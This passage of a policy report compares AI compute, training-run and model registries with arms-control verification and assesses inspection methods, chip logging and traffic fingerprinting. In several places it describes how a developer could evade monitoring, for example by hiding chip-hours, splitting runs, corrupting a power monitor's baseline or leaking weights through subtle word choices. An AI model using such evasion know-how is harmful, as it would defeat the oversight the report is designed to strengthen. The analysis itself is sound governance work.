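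The standard agreements were not designed to find secret facilities. Baker collects several explanations from experts, though there is little documentary evidence for them. Negotiators apparently thought that intelligence agencies would find and report secret facilities, that most countries couldn't build everything a weapons programme needs, and that governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked. Iraq disproved the assumption about intelligence agencies.

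The good record at declared sites may partly reflect this weakness, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to avoid buildings that inspectors visit each month. Similarly, if a registry of clusters made large registered sites hard to misuse, a developer planning a forbidden run would look for chips elsewhere.

After Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, the IAEA wrote a voluntary Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it must report more kinds of buildings and activities, and inspectors can request access to almost any location. Baker knows of no major failure under the protocol, but the only known test was Iran's undeclared activity. The IAEA detected that activity but could not establish the details. In 2021, 132 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in force, and the agency was still assessing whether 60 of them had undeclared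 materials or activities.

The IAEA also depends heavily on others to tell it where to look for undeclared facilities. In three of the four countries where it has investigated such facilities, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies.

Declarations can still help expose a secret programme. Inspectors found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Baker argues that a duty to report forces a dishonest government to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. Similarly, if an AI developer had to declare its chips, dates and utilisation for each training run, inspectors would have several figures to compare.

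### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires governments to declare plants, depending on the chemicals and quantities involved. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also used to make common plastics. A government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors may routinely visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes. For BZ, an incapacitating drug with very few peaceful uses, the threshold for declaring a plant is one kilogram.

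An AI registry could copy this structure by listing only data centres that have hosted a training run above some size. It would then omit sites that only run models for customers, which a capacity threshold would include. But officials would need to know what the chips had been used for, and they couldn't find out by taking a sample, as they can at a chemical plant. The convention can also set separate thresholds for different chemicals, such as BZ and phosgene, whereas the same H100 chip can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer harmless questions.

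Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused country cannot refuse. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons. The other members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Wasil and colleagues consider the case largely unresolved, partly because Russia protected Syria at the UN Security Council.

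The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspections. Members are supposed to report each year on their research centres, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. These reports form a kind of registry, but no international body verifies them. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention while running a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 workers. Western governments learned the programme's scale from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989.

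The United States rejected a plan for inspections in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report that it did so because it worried about companies' secrets and believed a country could still hide substantial work in laboratories it had no duty to declare. A cluster registry has the same weakness if developers can do dangerous work below its threshold.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic about agreements on training that needs very large numbers of chips. Baker argues that if governments first develop ways to check chips without exposing the owners' secrets, and set up a modest system they can strengthen later, the remaining problems will be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled.

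Registering compute clusters would be easier than nuclear arms control in some ways. Fewer companies make advanced chips than mine uranium or run nuclear facilities. McKernon and colleagues reasonably worry that a list of clusters could leak, but that risk looks manageable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a greater one when they told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, because they thought the agreement was worth it.

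A large cluster is visible from outside, like a missile silo or a chemical plant, but it has many lawful uses where a silo has only one purpose. A treaty that copied START I would count every cluster as if it were always training at full scale. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would count as 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP every 90 days, even if half its chips were serving customers. This overcount would do little harm in a plain registry. If the treaty capped the total, however, owners would lose capacity they were using lawfully and would probably ask for a count of actual use. Counting actual use would require much closer access, as it did under New START.

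AI chips are closer to nuclear material, because inspectors can give each one an identity and check that it is still where it should be. However, plutonium that is still in its cans can't be in a bomb, while 1,000 chips that are all in their racks may still have spent the past month on a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by counting a facility's material again. Nobody can recount the operations of a finished run. Enriching uranium also leaves distinctive particles that inspectors can find later, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

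In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate things to detect. They think inspectors at a data centre would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect an unauthorised run.

SALT I limited launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each one. A treaty that limited chips could leave a similar gap. Developers would have a stronger reason to get more out of each chip, and a cluster's registry entry would stay the same while the models it could train got better. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed the problem by moving from counting launchers to counting warheads, but this took almost two decades.

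Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, went on to cover every declared nuclear facility in a country, and only later began looking for secret ones. This history favours starting with a registry of large clusters, provided the law lets officials ask about training runs from the start. Such powers can be hard to add later. Each country had to agree separately to the Additional Protocol, which expanded the IAEA's powers, and many did not.

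Of the three units, finished models are the least like the weapons that treaties have counted. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Someone can copy it in hours, whereas a country needs more plutonium to build another warhead. Counting copies would be hopeless, although a registry could still list each model once, much as START I listed each type of missile. Pathogens are perhaps a closer comparison, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, and the treaty banning biological weapons still has no agreed unit to count.

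## Checking declared entries by inspection and hardware

Once someone has filed an entry, an inspector needs independent evidence to compare it with. That evidence is different for each unit.

| Unit | What the inspector compares with the entry | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cluster | Number and type of chips, serial numbers, network links, power supply | Knowing what the chips did between visits |
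| Training run | Chips, dates and utilisation; parameters and data; bills, logs and saved weights | Proving that the records describe the job that actually ran |
| Model | The file of weights, the versions in use, test results | Showing that staff and customers use that file and no other |

### Comparing estimates of the same run

The easiest way to check a run is to compare the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of its training compute. Erben and colleagues cite research that found the two estimates differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some inputs. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer has broken the rules.

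The chips in the 100,000-chip project performed about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the developer reports a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 10^13 training tokens, the parameter-based estimate is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of that. Either the developer has understated the parameters or the data, or the chips spent most of the 90 days on something else.

Waiting for a tenfold gap before asking questions seems too lenient. A developer could report 5 × 10^25 FLOP based on its chips and 9 × 10^24 based on its parameters. These figures differ by less than sixfold, but only the first is above the EU threshold. Officials could reasonably ask about any gap above threefold and keep the tenfold limit for presuming wrongdoing.

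Electricity use gives a third estimate. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to document training time, computing resources and known or estimated energy use. An H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so the project's 216 million chip-hours would use 270 gigawatt-hours. A developer that declared only half the chip-hours would have to explain the rest of the electricity, though it could attribute it to other jobs on the site.

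These comparisons work badly against a careful liar. If a developer reports half its true chip-hours and half its true token count, both estimates will halve and still match. Erben and colleagues accept that officials can't do more than make such cross-checks unless they, or a third party they trust, have access to the hardware.

### A cloud provider's records

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has records that the developer did not write. Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit in which the provider calculates the computation in each of a customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours billed. If the listed jobs explain only 180 million of 216 million billed chip-hours, the other 36 million need an explanation. Avellar and Grunewald consider the audit fairly invasive and suggest limiting it to large customers in places where the risk of forbidden use is high.

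Even a complete bill gives only an upper limit on the size of a run. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often depend on foreign governments for access. As a simpler start, they suggest that developers ask their cloud providers for the records and submit them voluntarily. This would help honest companies prove their figures, but the records would be weaker evidence for a company like Google, which develops models and owns its cloud.

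Software can help distinguish training from other work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power use, network traffic and chip activity. But these results come from settings where nobody was trying to fool the software.

Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose officials use software to classify 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs, and it misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the undeclared runs along with about 50 other jobs. Inspectors could follow up on a list of that length, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for a fine because most of the flagged jobs would be false alarms.

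### What inspectors can check on site

Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, although it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. A declared cluster of 100,000 chips would fill about 12,500 eight-chip servers. Inspectors could count the servers, open a random sample to check the chips' types and serial numbers, and trace the network cables to see which machines can work together.

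Inspectors would also have to trace the power cables. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that hidden cables or unmetered backup generators could make electricity readings too low. It also suggests checking the building's design during construction for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and installing cameras that show signs of tampering. The cameras would give inspectors some evidence of whether chips had moved between visits.

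Remote location checks would be of limited use to a cluster registry. Nvidia plans to verify the location of chips at cloud companies outside the United States, using a tool that covers 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The company has given no start date, and the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This should be enough to notice many chips that have gone abroad. (One estimate cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.) But it couldn't distinguish a registered data centre from an unregistered one in the same town.

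For a training run, inspectors would spend more time at the developer's offices. Wasil and colleagues list interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly reviews of code. Inspectors could question many people on a large project. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3 and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, so a false account would need many people to tell the same story. Inspectors will have fewer people to question as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

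To check a model's entry, an inspector can compute a hash of the weights, which is a short string of characters derived from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. If the registry holds the hash, the inspector can confirm in minutes or hours that a file on the company's servers is the registered one. A developer that updates its model every week would need to register a new hash each time, even if all the versions belong to one family.

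A file that matches the registered model doesn't prove that the company uses it. To test that, an inspector could take a random sample of logged questions, run them again on the registered weights, and see whether the answers match those the service gave at the time. This comparison is difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers on different hardware.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the main American developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors may have enough access to compare hashes and deployed versions with registry entries, and could do so if a government gave them that task. However, a regulator might want to choose the auditors itself, since the companies will be paying them.

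### How chip logs and retraining would work

An inspector who visits in December can't see what a chip was doing in June. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme to solve this problem, named after a language model that DeepMind had trained. It has six steps:

1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it. Because the timing is random, the owner can't swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
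2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and complete copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching weights and identify the run they came from. At this stage it hands over only hashes of the transcript, so its data and methods stay secret.
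5. The developer then loads the real transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of the training. If the transcript is genuine, each stretch should end very close to the weights that the developer saved at that point.
6. Software on the trusted cluster checks the transcript against the rules, such as a limit on training compute or a ban on certain data, and reports the result.

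Inspectors need to check only a few chips to catch a very large run. If the 90-day run occupies all 100,000 chips, about 95% of them will have saved at least one copy in any 30 days, so checking almost any single chip would be enough to detect the run. If a run occupies only 1% of the chips, inspectors need to check about 240 to have a 90% chance of finding one that took part.

Shavit calculated that for an owner with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year to catch a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but only 60 to catch one slightly above 10^26. About 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, could look for runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each more powerful than an H100. The world has since acquired about 20 million AI chips, which would roughly double the work if they were all as fast as Shavit assumed.

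These figures assume that a forbidden run continues to about twice the limit. Weights copied before a run reaches the limit can't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. To catch runs earlier, inspectors would have to set their own limit lower and sample more chips.

### Where the scheme is weak

A cheating developer might try to invent a transcript that leads to the right weights but leaves out the forbidden data. Other researchers had already found ways to fool the retraining check that Shavit built on. Tiny rounding differences also make two repetitions of an honest run produce different weights, so inspectors have to allow some error, which a cheating developer may be able to exploit.

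Shavit suggested making the developer commit to its data by filing a hash of it before training begins. The developer wouldn't yet know which weights the chips would save, so it couldn't design false data to match them. But in reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become training data, so the developer can't hash them before training. This gap has widened since 2023 as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning.

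A developer might also describe one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit proposed requiring every run to start from random weights that the inspector can reproduce. This works for pre-training, but post-training has to start from an existing model. An updated rule would need to accept either random weights or the recorded final weights of another declared run.

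Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security features. Others do climate modelling or similar work, which the logging software cannot easily recognise. Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt until researchers solve this. In 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology for the whole scheme was not yet available.

### What tests have shown since 2023

Researchers have since built and tested pieces of the retraining check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the person training the model files a hash of the saved weights, and the verifier then uses a random number generated after the filing to choose which segments to repeat. The trainer can delete the segments the verifier doesn't choose, which saves a lot of storage. *OVIG* (2026) deals with the small differences that appear when an honest verifier repeats the work on another device.

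*ReplayAudit* (2026) reports a test on a model with 7 billion parameters. The verifier picked ten random points in a fine-tuning run, accepted the first seven it repeated and stopped at the eighth. The test took a little over six minutes. This is progress, but the job was small enough for a single high-end chip. For a run that needs tens of thousands of chips, repeating even a short stretch may require a large trusted cluster.

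Retraining can confirm that a declared run took place as described, but only evidence from the chips themselves can show that they did nothing else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around the supply to measure the current flowing into a chip. The monitor first learned the current pattern of declared work and then raised an alarm whenever the current departed from it. It detected all 188 episodes in which the operator hid training among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

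The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is tolerable for one chip, but at that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large run occupies many chips for days, so inspectors could look for groups of chips that repeatedly trigger alarms together. Kimpson's test doesn't show how well this would work.

Kimpson also found that if the operator secretly trains a model while the monitor is learning what normal work looks like, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the initial recordings, and probably repeat them whenever the developer changed its software.

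### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to copy data passing between chips and the other to measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the rest.

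A complete system must verify four things: that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared clusters did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared clusters. Someone trying to cheat will evade whichever check is easiest to get around. Even perfect retraining checks would therefore add little if nobody measured the rest of the cluster's activity.

The methods that rely on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how reliable they would be against a determined government. Security features inside chips could eventually give the most exact evidence, but researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in other companies' products. Replacing chips that turn out to be insecure would also be expensive. Four million H100s, for example, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

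Ansari reviewed 20 methods and rated how close each was to use:

| Ansari's rating in April 2026 | Methods most relevant to registry entries |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud records, power monitoring, workload classification with cooperative customers, physical inspection |
| Near term | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research | Secure counters of operations on chips, secure reports on what a chip has run, retraining checks |
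| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start until several parties have signed |

H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and power. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software, so their readings are only as trustworthy as the owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A programme that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034.

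How secure the hardware has to be depends on who might cheat. Ansari thinks existing techniques could, in principle, stop a company that only wants to avoid reporting, because it would mostly look for software flaws. A government could open individual chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of them would be too expensive. The greater danger is that a government adds a secret flaw at the factory. Ansari recommends making hardware that reveals tampering rather than trying to make it tamper-proof, and this seems more realistic.

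The methods most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a non-expert's overview, David (in Somerville) (2026) similarly concludes that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to reopen. The field is still small, and Perrigo (2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the problem in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

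### Recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster

In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues proposed, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, placing a device on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The device would calculate hashes of the traffic and send only those to the inspector, while the owner stored the traffic itself. Later, the inspector could pick any hash and require the owner to reproduce the matching data and the computation behind it in a secure facility.

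The device also has to stop the owner from hiding messages in the traffic. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information. Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, because optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals and both contribute to the random numbers that the device uses.

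Storage would be affordable. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner of 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives for this would cost some €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and more efficient storage should reduce that figure a great deal.

Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware, though other engineers have built most of its components and run them at high speed. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the design in software at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much.

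The design also leaves a large leak, because an owner could hide information in the model's answers through small word choices that an inspector would accept as normal variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Developers can reduce the leak by making models give exactly the same answer each time they repeat a calculation. DeepSeek has published software that does this, apparently with little loss of speed.

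For a registry, the device would be most useful for checking models, because an inspector could confirm that the registered weights had produced a sample of real answers. It is less suited to finding hidden runs, because the chips could still train an undeclared model and the device would only make it difficult to get the weights or answers out. It also depends on the owner having no other way to send data, so inspectors would have to monitor the building as well.

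### A year in the life of 100,000 chips

The chip-hour gives inspectors a simple way to combine these checks. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and its owner should be able to say where they went. Suppose the owner files this account:

| Declared use | Chip-hours | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 216 million | 24.7% |
| Experiments | 300 million | 34.2% |
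| Inference | 300 million | 34.2% |
| Maintenance | 40 million | 4.6% |
| Not accounted for | 20 million | 2.3% |
| Total | 876 million | 100% |

The missing 20 million chip-hours could have supplied about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times the EU threshold, even though they are a small share of the cluster's total for the year. This assumes that each chip sustains 40% of 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. The owner could have accumulated those hours by running 2,283 chips all year or the entire cluster for just over eight days.

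Chips also sit idle between jobs, so a gap of this size is not evidence of cheating. Its importance depends on how large a run could fit into it. To rule out an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP, the account has to balance to within 69 million chip-hours, or 7.9% of the year's total. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it has to balance to within 0.8%, and for the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, to within 0.08%. Ordinary records might be accurate enough for 10^26 FLOP, but they would probably not be for the EU's threshold and would not be for the treaty's limit.

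Utilisation makes such precision even harder. The large run needs 216 million chip-hours if the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed. If they achieve 44%, it needs only 196 million, and the owner could use the other 20 million in secret while the declared figures still appear to add up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors assume a high but achievable utilisation. At 50%, they would credit the run with 173 million chip-hours and ask about the other 43 million, which an honest owner with less efficient software might be unable to account for.

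An owner could hide more computation in the broad categories than in the missing hours. If a tenth of the "experiments" were really one training run, it would have used 30 million chip-hours and about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A registry could require owners to list every job above a million chip-hours separately. The experiments category could contain at most 300 such jobs. Hiding a run of 10^25 FLOP would then require splitting it into at least seven pieces, with each later piece starting from the weights of the one before.

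Inspectors can compare the inference figure with what the company sold. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume, 300 million chip-hours would produce about 2.2 × 10^15 tokens. If billing records and internal logs showed only 1.8 × 10^15, about 50 million chip-hours would be unexplained. The rate varies with the model and how busy the service is, so inspectors would need measurements from the actual system.

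Shavit's chip logs would handle small gaps much better than bookkeeping. If the missing 20 million chip-hours went to a run on 2,283 chips all year, inspectors could check about 105 chips in any month and have a 90% chance of finding one that took part. If the whole cluster did the run in eight days, three chips would be enough. Inspectors would get weights from the logs for which the owner had no acceptable transcript, whatever utilisation it had declared. Until such logs exist, a regulator that relies on accounts should not claim it can rule out runs much smaller than about a tenth of a cluster's yearly capacity.

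### Linking the entries

The account works only if the registries refer to each other. The cluster's entry gives the total of 876 million chip-hours. Each run's entry has to list the clusters it used, the chip-hours it took from each, and hashes of its starting and final weights. Each model's entry has to name the run that produced its weights.

With these links, officials could do several checks without visiting a site. They could add up the runs on each cluster and see whether any chips were listed in two places at once. If the developer rents its chips from two providers, the providers' figures should add up to the developer's. If a company sells a model whose weights don't match the final weights of any registered run, an undeclared run may have produced it. If a run has finished and no model has appeared, officials can ask whether the developer abandoned the weights or is using them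 internally.

Links would also solve a problem in the earlier example of a project just above the EU threshold, where the duty to notify could depend on whether one company or two did the work. Separate registries can't solve this, but if the post-training run's entry shows that it started from the pre-training run's final weights, officials can add up the compute of both runs, whoever carried them out. This works only if the threshold for listing a run is well below the threshold that matters for the finished model.

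Hashes won't establish every connection between models. Compressing a model to serve customers more cheaply changes its hash, even without any training. The entry would need to record the conversion, which an inspector could repeat at little cost. A merged model's entry needs a link to each of its parent models. Distillation is harder to check because the student model's weights contain no simple trace of the teacher, so officials would have to rely on records of where the training data came from.

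### Keeping linked entries secret

A linked registry would be a more tempting target for spies than a list of models, because it would reveal how much each company spends on its next model, how efficiently it trains, and which building holds the weights. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, information about what clusters do is much more sensitive than information about who owns them, since full declarations of use would contain weights, data and code.

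The registry doesn't need to hold any of that content. Companies can keep their weights and transcripts and give the registry hashes, which commit them to a particular version without revealing it. One office could keep the locations of clusters and another the details of runs, with only code numbers in common. The checks on chip-hours need only totals, so nobody has to know what an experiment was about.

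When inspectors need to examine the content, they could use a trusted cluster that releases only a pass or a fail. Some chips also support Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program without showing each other their data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. Ansari reports that the versions on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, so they could not cover a large training run.

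A hash also gives little protection to a fact with few possible values. Cankaya and colleagues show that if a hash covers only one token, an inspector can identify the token by hashing every token in the model's vocabulary, about 200,000 in all. The same method would reveal the number of chips in a run if a registry stored a hash of that number alone, because a computer can try every plausible number in a moment. Companies would have to add a long random code to each short entry before hashing it, and reveal the code only when an inspector asked for the figure.
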